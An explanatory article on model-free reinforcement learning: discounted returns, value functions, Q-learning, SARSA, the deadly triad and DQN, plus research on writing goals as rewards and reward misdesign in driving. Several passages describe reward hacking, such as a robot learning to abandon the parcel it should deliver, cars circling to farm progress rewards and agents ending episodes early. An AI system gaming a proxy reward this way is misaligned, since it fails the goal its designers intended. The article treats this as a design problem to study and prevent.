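# Model-free reinforcement learning: how agents learn long-horizon goals from reward, and how reward design goes wrong

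## How an agent learns from reward without a model of its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices to increase the total score. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program trains on examples labeled with the right answer. In model-free reinforcement learning, the program improves its choices directly from experience, without building a model of how its environment works.

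Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, list competitive games, robotics, autonomous driving, power systems and healthcare among the applications of reinforcement learning, and consider it central to fine-tuning large language models. A language model's reward may come from people's judgements of its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether its answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

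### Agent, environment and return

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state, meaning the situation it is in, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. A policy may prescribe one action per state or give each action a probability.

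Suppose a robot starts on square 0 of a row of five squares, numbered 0 to 4. It can move one square left or right at a time. If it tries to move left from square 0, it stays where it is. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching square 4 and 0 for every other move. The state is the number of the square the robot is on, and "always move right" is a policy.

Reaching square 4 also ends the episode, which is a complete run from a starting state to a final one. Many tasks divide naturally into episodes, which can vary in length. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example of a chatbot conversation, whose length depends on what both sides say. Other tasks, such as keeping a power grid stable, have no natural end.

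What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later rewards usually counting for less. If rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, the return from that step is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. First, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to infinity without discounting, but it adds up to 10 with γ = 0.9. Second, it favours reaching a goal sooner. One can also interpret γ as the probability that the interaction continues at each step.

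With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight to square 4 collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If it instead bumps into the left-hand end, steps right, steps back, and then walks to square 4, it takes seven moves and its return falls to 0.9⁶ × 10, or about 5.31. Without discounting, both routes would return 10, and the reward would give the robot no reason to prefer the shorter one.

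The formula also has a recursive form, Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁. The return at each step is that step's reward plus the discounted return from the next step, so one can work backwards from the end. Moving right from square 3 is worth 10. Moving right from square 2 gives no immediate reward but leads to square 3, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving right is worth 8.1 from square 1 and 7.29 from square 0.

### The Markov decision process and the meaning of "model"

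The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. The reward function specifies the reward for each action in each state.

The robot's transition probabilities are all 0 or 1 because a move always has the same result. On a slippery floor, a move might succeed only 80% of the time and otherwise leave the robot in place. Moving right from square 3 would then be worth about 9.76 instead of 10, because the robot sometimes has to try again, which delays the reward.

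"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The robot satisfies it, because a move from square 2 has the same result however the robot got there. But whether the assumption holds depends on what the agent can observe. If the robot had a sensor that detected only whether there was a wall immediately to its left, it could not tell squares 1, 2 and 3 apart. Murphy calls this partial observability, and a simple remedy is to treat the last few observations together as the state.

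In reinforcement learning, "model" means the transition probabilities and the reward function, which together are everything needed to simulate the environment. A language model is a model of text, so training one by a model-free method is not a contradiction.

### Two value functions

A reward scores one step. To choose well, an agent needs an estimate of everything that follows, and two functions express this.

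- V(s), the state value, is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy from there.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards.

"Expected" means averaged over the randomness in both the environment and the policy's choices. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions, weighted by how often the policy picks each one.

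Both functions depend on the policy, so the same square can have very different values under different policies. The table gives the robot's values with γ = 0.9.

| Square | V, if the robot flips a coin for every move | Q of moving right, then always right | Q of moving left, then always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.75 | 7.29 | 6.56 |
| 1 | 3.36 | 8.10 | 6.56 |
| 2 | 4.72 | 9.00 | 7.29 |
| 3 | 7.12 | 10.00 | 8.10 |

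Square 0 has a value of 2.75 for a robot that moves at random and 7.29 for one that always moves right. The last two columns show how much a single wrong move lowers the value. From square 3, a step to the left wastes two moves, one away and one back, so the value drops from 10 to 8.1. From square 0, a step to the left hits the wall and wastes only one move.

In any process with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. For the robot, that policy is "always move right". An agent that knows the Q values of such a policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q value in its current state. Knowing only V is not enough. A robot on square 2 that knows square 3 is worth more than square 1 must also know which move leads to which square, and that is part of the model, so Q is especially important to methods that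 have no model.

### Planning with a model, and learning without one

When the model is known, the agent can plan, which means computing the best policy from the model without having to act. One classical procedure, value iteration, sets every Q value to zero and then repeatedly replaces each one with the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q value in the next state. For the robot, the first round gives 10 for moving right from square 3, and the second gives 9 for moving right from square 2. After four rounds all the rightward values are exact, and a fifth round makes the remaining leftward values exact.

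Planning is also quick in the number of rounds it needs. Chen and colleagues show that each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so with γ = 0.9 an error of 10 falls below 0.01 within 66 rounds however many states there are, though each round takes longer when there are more states. The bigger obstacle is that someone has to supply the model. The rules of a board game are a ready-made model, but nobody can write down the exact transition probabilities for a busy road or a sick patient.

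An agent without a model has to learn from samples, each a record of one state, one action, the reward that followed and the next state. A model-based method uses the samples to estimate transition probabilities and rewards, then plans with those estimates. A model-free method uses the samples to adjust its values or its policy directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides model-free methods into value-based methods, which derive the policy from an estimated value function, and policy optimisation, which adjusts the policy itself.

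In its clumsy seven-move episode, the robot sees the results of six of its eight possible moves, and those six results are enough for a planner to choose "move right" on every square. The simplest value-based method starts its estimates at zero and corrects one of them after each move. After the same episode, it has changed only one number, the estimate for moving right from square 3, and it will need several more episodes before that information reaches square 0. The other six moves also showed something about the layout of the squares, but the method discarded it.

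This waste of experience is the main drawback of going without a model. Chen and colleagues quantified it for Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, in the setting where the learner keeps a table of values and can sample any state and action at will. To estimate every Q value within a given error, plain Q-learning needs roughly 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the best model-based method, ignoring logarithmic terms, which is about 10 times as many at γ = 0.9 and about 100 times at γ = 0.99. Q-learning really is that slow on a problem with only four states and two actions, so the gap isn't an artefact of loose analysis. These are worst cases for one algorithm, though, and it is still an open question whether another model-free method could match the best possible sample count in every regime while using little memory.

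The advantage of model-free methods is that they need less memory. A table of transition probabilities needs one entry for every combination of state, action and next state, while a table of Q values needs one for every combination of state and action. That is 50 entries against 10 for the five squares, and 400 million against 40,000 for a modest problem with 10,000 states and four actions. Chen and colleagues count an algorithm as model-free if it stores substantially less than the full model would take.

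A learned model can also be reused when the task changes. If the reward moved from square 4 to square 2, everything the robot had learned about where its moves lead would still hold, whereas its old Q values would send it to the wrong place. But a learned model saves experience only if its predictions are good, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a failure called model bias, in which the agent exploits errors in its own model. Planning searches for the highest value, so it tends to find errors that make a move look better than it is. Suppose a sensor fault left the robot's model with a false entry, according to which moving left from square 0 leads to square 4. Planning would value that move at 10, above the true best of 7.29, and the robot would push against the wall until new samples corrected the entry.

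Results on harder tasks do not settle which approach is better. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) reported that DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model and trains on experience simulated with it, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It used one graphics processor for nine days and no human data. An earlier system, VPT, used 720 processors for nine days and began by imitating human players. The two systems controlled the game through different sets of actions, so this gap overstates what the learned model contributed.

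Two years later, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) made the opposite case in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that learned models add complexity and run slowly. Their model-free method, MR.Q, was competitive with both specialised and general-purpose methods across 118 test environments with the same settings throughout. DreamerV3 still beat it on Atari video games, but used about 40 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Like model-based methods, MR.Q trains its network to predict rewards and next states. This gives it a useful internal description of the situation, but the agent never plans with those predictions. Fujimoto and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of learning a model comes from this description.

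Whether an agent should learn a model probably depends on how hard experience is to collect. If each sample wears out a real robot or puts a patient at risk, learning a model is often worthwhile. When a fast simulator can supply plenty of samples, a model-free method can still be the better choice, because it does little computation on each sample even though it needs many more of them.

### The intended goal and the reward that stands in for it

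Whether or not it has a model, the agent learns what to aim for from the reward. The intended goal is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the reward that trains the agent, which stands in for that goal. For the robot described so far, the two match if the designer only wants the robot to be on square 4.

Suppose, however, that the designer wants a parcel delivered. The parcel lies on square 0, the robot has a third action that loads it, and the reward is still 10 for reaching square 4. Loading takes one step, so a robot that delivers the parcel earns a return of 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, while a robot that leaves it behind earns 7.29. The better the learning method works, therefore, the more reliably the robot will learn to leave the parcel behind. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that the agent gains proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal.

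The designer can fix this case by giving the reward of 10 only when the robot arrives with the parcel. Delivery is then worth 6.56 and the empty trip is worth nothing. The new reward is a closer proxy for what the designer wants, though the robot would still earn the full reward for a parcel that arrived broken.

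## Writing the goal as a reward

A better reward fixed the parcel robot's fault, but a designer may not always be able to find one. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, conjectured that a suitable reward always exists. Under his reward hypothesis, everything people mean by a goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received step by step. A reward that fails to capture the intended goal is then always the designer's mistake, unless the hypothesis is false and some goals have no correct reward.

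### Goals that no reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by separating the task from the reward. The designer first decides what counts as doing the task well, then looks for a reward that conveys it. The paper considers three forms a task could take.

- A set of acceptable policies: the designer sorts all policies into good and bad.
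- An ordering of policies: the designer ranks policies, for instance as excellent, tolerable or dangerous, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of runs: the designer ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. This can capture a wish such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty.

Abel and colleagues considered only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on anything earlier. Such a reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible return from the starting state and every other policy earns less. For each of the three forms, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

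A cleaning robot can illustrate one of their counterexamples, which has two states and two actions. The robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, and either sweeps or mops on each visit. The designer wants one room swept and the other mopped, so two policies are acceptable (sweep the kitchen and mop the hall, or the reverse) and two are not (sweep both, or mop both).

A Markov reward assigns one number each to sweeping the kitchen, mopping the kitchen, sweeping the hall and mopping the hall. With γ = 0.9 and a start in the kitchen, kitchen rewards have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26, and hall rewards have 4.74. A policy's return is therefore 5.26 times its kitchen reward plus 4.74 times its hall reward. The two acceptable policies together include each of the four events once, and so do the two unacceptable policies, so both pairs have the same total return whatever numbers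 the designer picks. If both acceptable policies earn the highest return, both unacceptable ones must earn it too.

The goal depends on how the choices in two rooms fit together, but the reward scores each choice separately. Abel and colleagues found the same difficulty with a grid task in which the agent should always move in the same direction, no matter which.

They also devised a procedure that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. For each acceptable policy, and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, it computes how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These are the weights that turn rewards into a return, like 5.26 and 4.74 above. The procedure then treats the rewards as unknowns and requires all acceptable policies to have equal returns and each of the neighbouring policies to fall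 short by some margin. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such conditions, finds the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. For the cleaning robot the largest margin is zero, so no reward works.

Abel and colleagues ran the procedure on batches of 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, in environments with a handful of states and actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not confined to contrived cases, although real designers' goals are hardly random either. The procedure has limited use as a design tool because it needs the transition probabilities and a list of good policies, and a designer who uses model-free learning usually has neither.

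### When the hypothesis holds

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) considered preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories, instead of preferences over policies. They proved that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five conditions.

- Completeness: given any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
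- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a designer who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if the designer ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
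- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and they guarantee that the designer can score each whole history with a single number, its utility. A reward then always exists in a weak sense, because the designer can reward the agent with the change in utility after every step. But computing that change may require remembering everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes this need by making the utility of a history equal to the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. This is the recursive formula for the return, except that γ may vary from step to step.

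The cleaning robot's task breaks the fifth condition, which allows an earlier step to weaken or erase a preference about what follows, but not to reverse it. The designer prefers that the robot mop the hall if it has swept the kitchen, and sweep the hall if it has mopped the kitchen.

A Markov reward can express the task if the state also records the robot's last job, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for each job that differs from the one before. Whether a goal has a Markov reward thus depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. However, adding more history to the state can make the state space very large, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

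Abel and colleagues gave another counterexample, in which the designer distinguishes between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case because their framework ranks policies only by the histories they produce, and these two policies produce identical histories.

Limits are harder to express as a reward. Suppose a delivery firm wants the fastest possible service with an average of at most one speeding fine a week. A careful driver gets no fines and a fast driver gets two a week, so the firm prefers the careful one. Now suppose a coin toss each week gives the van either to the chosen driver or to a third driver, who never gets fined. If the firm chooses the fast driver, the average falls to one fine a week, which is within the limit, and deliveries are quicker than with the careful driver. The firm now prefers the fast driver,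 and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with limits can also violate continuity.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) solves the cleaning problem without memory by setting limits on two reward totals. Mopping earns 1 on the first scale and −1 on the second, and an acceptable policy must total at least 2 on the first and at least −8 on the second. The discounted amount of mopping must therefore lie between 2 and 8. That amount is 4.74 or 5.26 for a robot that mops one room, which is within the limits, but 0 for one that sweeps both rooms and 10 for one that mops both.

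The theorem therefore settles the hypothesis only for designers whose preferences meet all five conditions, and a firm that caps its fines is not obviously irrational. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several richer ways to state a goal, including temporal logic formulas, which can describe the order of events, and programs that compute rewards. Markov rewards remain the standard largely because they suit efficient algorithms such as value iteration.

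### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim from the reward hypothesis, which is about which goals a reward can represent. The paper proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, arise from maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment. Its main evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned openings, tactics and endgames from a reward of +1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and nothing in between.

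They also argued that the choice of reward matters little for producing intelligence. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. If they are right, an agent's abilities are no evidence that its reward was well chosen, because the pebble collector could become highly capable without doing anything people wanted.

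TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) reported the objection that Silver and colleagues' claim is too vague to mean much and rests on repeated assertion. The objection has some merit, because they do not specify how much experience an agent would need, and they concede that learning fails in some artificial environments. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denied that reward maximisation explains abilities such as language, perception and social intelligence.

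In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accepted that a single reward can produce some abilities, including learning and imitation, but objected to reducing several conflicting objectives to one number. Silver and colleagues had already argued that a reward can be a weighted combination of objectives, but weighting can miss the best compromise. Suppose one car design scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third design always scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third design, even if every customer would prefer it.

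Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that tracks its objectives separately can adjust quickly when priorities change, and that training a very capable system on a single numerical reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour. These points are more about whether such a reward is a good way to direct an agent than about whether it can make the agent intelligent.

### The rest of the specification

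A full task specification includes the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step, as well as the reward. Changing any of these can change which policy is best.

In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a simple example of how the discount factor γ determines which behavior is best. An agent repeatedly chooses between a loop that gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and a loop that gives a reward of 0 and then 2. The loop with the immediate reward is better when γ is below 0.5, and the other is better when γ is above 0.5.

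Discounting is applied per time step, so its effect in seconds depends on the step length. At ten steps a second, which is common in automated driving, γ = 0.99 reduces the weight of a reward to 10% after about 23 seconds. At one step a second, the same γ takes almost four minutes to do so. A reader therefore needs the step length, as well as the reward and the discount factor, to tell how far ahead the car is supposed to look.

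Researchers often don't fully describe the reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step they used. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten in depth. Only one of the ten fully described all four, and Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers about the other nine.

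### Checking a reward for faults

Knox and colleagues proposed eight ways to check a reward with little or no agent training. Failing any of the first four checks reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Pay for a manner of acting instead of a result | A reward for staying in the centre of the lane |
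| Wrong ordering | A higher return for a run that people agree is worse | More reward for crashing halfway than for staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | A higher expected return for gambles that people would refuse | Approval of a trip with a 10% chance of a crash |
| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour that earns reward | Driving in circles to collect rewards for progress |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no effect on the reward | Passenger comfort |
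| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome | A collision penalty and a repair bill |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjustments made until one algorithm performs well | All eight teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Unstated parts of the specification | Nine of the ten papers |

The ordering check needs only arithmetic. Suppose a car earns 1 for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a collision. A car that completes four stretches and then crashes earns 3, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for this comparison, and in seven of those nine, a drive that crashed halfway earned a higher return than never setting off.

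The other two rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but an agent maximising them may still take unreasonable risks. Suppose the reward is 100 for arriving, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying home. If the chance of a crash is p, driving has an expected return of 100(1 − p) − 100p = 100 − 200p, which is above zero whenever p is below 50%. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly should set off even with a 49% chance of crashing.

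To lower the acceptable risk p, the designer must raise the penalty. Driving and staying home are equally good when the penalty is 100 × (1 − p)/p.

| Highest acceptable chance of a crash | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| One in a million | 99,999,900 |

Allowing at most one crash in a million trips therefore requires a penalty of almost 100 million. No finite penalty can express the preference of a designer who accepts no risk at all, because that preference violates the continuity condition.

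Published penalties are far smaller. For crossing intersections, Isele and colleagues used a reward in 2018 that gave 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Without the step penalty, it favours crossing whenever the collision risk is below one in eleven. Knox and colleagues converted the rewards in the nine papers into the distance per collision at which driving becomes better than staying parked. Even the strictest reward favours driving at a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. One of the nine papers used a racing game, so it would be unfair to judge its reward by road standards.

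One possible reason for small penalties is that a heavy one can teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues say a designer can avoid this by starting from a reasonably good policy, or by beginning training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Large penalties can also be lost when a training set-up clips rewards, which means replacing any value outside a range such as −1 to 1 with the nearest limit. Clipping would turn 100 and −99,999,900 into 1 and −1, and the acceptable risk would return to 50%.

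### When ending early pays

A reward that looks reasonable can produce the wrong behavior if the agent can end the episode early. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, to encourage speed, and reaching a goal 30 steps away gives +20. Without discounting, walking straight to the goal gives a total reward of −30 + 20 = −10. If the agent can end the episode in one step, say by falling into a pit, its total is −1. Falling in is the better policy unless the goal reward exceeds 29. With γ = 0.9, the goal reward would have to exceed about 182, because discounting reduces a reward 30 steps away to less than 5% of its original value.

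Adding the same amount to every reward is not a safe fix either. Knox points out that this leaves the best policy unchanged when all episodes have the same length, but can change it when the agent's behaviour affects when an episode ends. The table gives the undiscounted returns in the pit example.

| Added to every step's reward | Fall into the pit | Walk straight to the goal | Wander for 100 steps, then go to the goal |
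|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −10 | −110 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 150 |

With nothing added, the agent does best by falling into the pit. Adding 1 makes the goal worth reaching but gives the agent no reason to hurry. Adding 2 makes every further step increase the return, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

Knox recommends choosing rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. If every episode ends at the goal, a reward of −1 per step without discounting makes the return equal to minus the time taken. The robot on the five squares would get −4 for walking straight to square 4 and −7 for its clumsy route. If an episode can also end in failure, the designer must also choose a reward for failure, and it must be lower than the return for the longest walk to the goal that the designer would still want the robot to make.

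## Learning what actions are worth

Once the designer has fixed a reward, a model-free agent has to find out from experience how much return each action brings. Value-based methods keep an estimate for each action in each state and correct it as experience comes in. The classic methods all use the same rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (target − old estimate)

Here α is the step size, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. With α = 0.5, it moves halfway. The methods differ in what they use as the target.

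### Waiting for the return, or estimating it

In Monte Carlo estimation, the agent finishes an episode, computes the return that followed each of its actions, and shifts each estimate towards that return. If the step size α is 1/n at the nth visit, the estimate is the average of all the returns so far.

In the robot's seven-move episode, bumping into the wall had a return of 5.31. The robot moved right from square 0 twice, with returns of 5.90 and 7.29. First-visit Monte Carlo counts only the 5.90, while every-visit Monte Carlo averages the two to get 6.60. With enough episodes, both methods converge to the correct value for the robot's policy.

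Monte Carlo estimates can take a long time to become accurate, because each return depends on everything that happens in the rest of the episode. A robot that flips a coin for every move gets a return of 10 from square 3 half the time, but otherwise it wanders and may get much less. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of returns, so making it 10 times smaller takes about 100 times as many returns. The return also can't be computed until the episode ends, and some tasks never end.

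Temporal-difference (TD) learning avoids the wait. After a single move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it updates the value of s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the robot values square 2 at 6 and square 3 at 9, and it moves from square 2 to square 3 and receives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so with α = 0.5 the estimate for square 2 rises from 6 to 7.05. Updating one estimate using another is called bootstrapping.

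Monte Carlo estimation and TD learning can give different estimates from the same data. Suppose an agent has passed through situation B in ten episodes, of which eight ended with a reward of 10 and two with nothing. Without discounting, both methods estimate B's value as 8. In one of the two failures, the agent reached B from situation A, which it visited only that once. Monte Carlo estimation gives A a value of 0, the only return recorded from it. TD learning, if repeated over the same ten episodes until its estimates settle, gives A a value of 8, because A led to B.

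If the Markov assumption holds, 8 is the better estimate, because what happens after B cannot depend on how the agent got there. But if A is a pothole that damages the robot, and the robot's description of B leaves out the damage, the Monte Carlo estimate may be closer to the truth.

### SARSA and Q-learning

An agent without a model needs Q values to choose its actions. SARSA learns these values with TD learning. It is named after the five things it uses: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′.

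| Method | Target for Q(s, a) |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | The full return that followed |
| SARSA | r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next |
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the highest estimate for any action in s′ |

SARSA is on-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of the best policy even while the agent follows another one. For the robot that flips a coin before every move, SARSA estimates that moving right from square 2 is worth about 6.41, because the robot will often turn back later. Q-learning's estimate is 9, the value if the robot moves right from then on.

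The distinction matters when an agent makes random moves to explore. A common textbook example is a grid with a cliff along one side, where each move gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. The shortest route runs along the edge. If the agent walks ten squares along it and picks one of four directions at random 10% of the time, it falls off in about 22% of its crossings. Q-learning learns the edge route anyway, since the best policy makes no random moves. SARSA's value estimates include the effect of random moves, so it learns a longer, safer route and collects more reward during training. If the agent gradually stops making random moves, both methods end up with the best route.

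### Q-learning on the five squares

Suppose the robot starts with every Q value at zero, uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and walks straight to square 4 in every run. In the first run, the first three moves earn nothing and lead to squares where all estimates are zero, so the estimates for those moves stay at zero. The last move earns 10, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5.

In the second run, the move from square 2 leads to a square whose best estimate is now 5. The target for that move is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate becomes 2.25. The estimate for the last move then rises from 5 to 7.5. The table gives the estimates for moving right.

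| After run | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0125 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| 20 | 7.28 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Exact value | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The starting square's value does not change until run four. A larger step size would not speed this up, because each run extends the effect of the reward back by only one square. If the goal were 100 moves away, the starting square's value would not change until run 100. Monte Carlo estimation with the same step size would give the four squares values of 3.65, 4.05, 4.5 and 5 after a single run.

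Q-learning can also catch up if the robot stores its moves and replays them. Replaying the first run from the last move to the first gives those moves values of 5, 2.25, 1.0125 and 0.46 in one pass.

### What the convergence proof requires

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that its estimates converge with probability 1 to the values of the best policy. The proof covers finite Markov decision processes and requires four conditions.

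- The agent stores a separate number for every state and action, as in a table.
- The rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For every state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the estimates can recover from any starting values. The sum of their squares is finite, about 0.64, so the effect of random variation dies away. A constant step size of 0.5 fails the condition, so the estimates would keep fluctuating if rewards were random. It works for the robot only because the same move always has the same result.

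The proof uses an imaginary stack of cards, with one card for each experience, the newest on top, and the initial estimates at the bottom. The stack defines a game. To take an action in a state, the player searches down the stack for a card that records that action in that state, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state it records, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. If the player reaches the bottom, they receive the initial estimate.

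Watkins and Dayan showed that the Q values after n experiences are exactly the best achievable returns in the game with n cards. As cards are added, the game's rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment, so the Q values approach the best achievable returns there. The cards do not have to follow the order of an actual journey, so the agent can learn from moves that someone else made.

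The guarantee requires the agent to try every action infinitely often, which no agent can do. Watkins and Dayan also warned that Q-learning may not converge if it stores its values in anything other than a table.

### Why a neural network can make values grow without limit

A table doesn't work for a video game, where the agent may never see the same screen twice. A neural network can estimate values for unfamiliar screens because all its estimates share the same parameters. But updating one state's value also changes the values of other states, possibly including the one whose value was used to compute the target.

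van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate the danger with an example that John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published in 1997. There are two states and one adjustable number, w. The estimated value is w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state always leads to the second, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of w is 0.

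Suppose w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, and the agent updates only the first state. The target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so w rises to 1.08. This also raises the second state's value to 2.16 and the next target to 1.944. Every update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates it is about 2,200, although the agent has received no reward.

Three ingredients have to come together for this to happen, and Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call them the deadly triad.

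- Function approximation: the two states share w. In a table, raising the first value would leave the second alone, and the growth would stop.
- Bootstrapping: the target contains an estimate. If the target were the actual return, which is 0, w would shrink to 0.
- Off-policy data: the agent updates the first state without updating the second as often as its own policy would visit it.

Whether w grows or shrinks depends on how often each state is updated. Suppose the second state leads back to itself nine times out of ten and otherwise ends the episode. On average, each update of the first state adds 0.8αw to w, and each update of the second subtracts 0.76αw. An agent that follows the process visits the second state ten times for every visit to the first, so w shrinks quickly. If the agent updates the two states equally often, w still grows, but slowly.

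Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* traces the problem to the lack of a fixed objective. In supervised learning the targets are fixed, but with bootstrapping they change whenever the network does.

Taking the highest estimate in the next state adds another source of error. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.5, and bootstrapping passes this excess back to earlier states. Double Q-learning corrects this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average in this example is 0.

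### The deep Q-network

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind made Q-learning work with a large neural network in the deep Q-network (DQN), which they presented in 2013 and described more fully in *Nature* in 2015. DQN received the screen images and score of Atari 2600 games and output one Q value for each joystick action. Across 49 games, the 2015 version performed at a level comparable to a professional games tester's, using the same network design and settings for every game.

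Two features stabilized DQN's learning. One was a replay buffer, which stored past moves so that the agent could train on random samples of them. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would bias the network towards recent events. Random sampling mixes old and new situations and lets the network learn from each move several times. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reported that performance deteriorated severely when DQN's developers disabled replay.

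The other feature was a target network, an older copy of the network that supplied the targets and changed only at intervals, so the targets stayed fixed in between. In the two-state example, this slows the growth of w but doesn't prevent it. A frozen copy with w = 1 gives a target of 1.8, the next copy gives a target of up to 3.24, and after ten copies w could be as high as 357.

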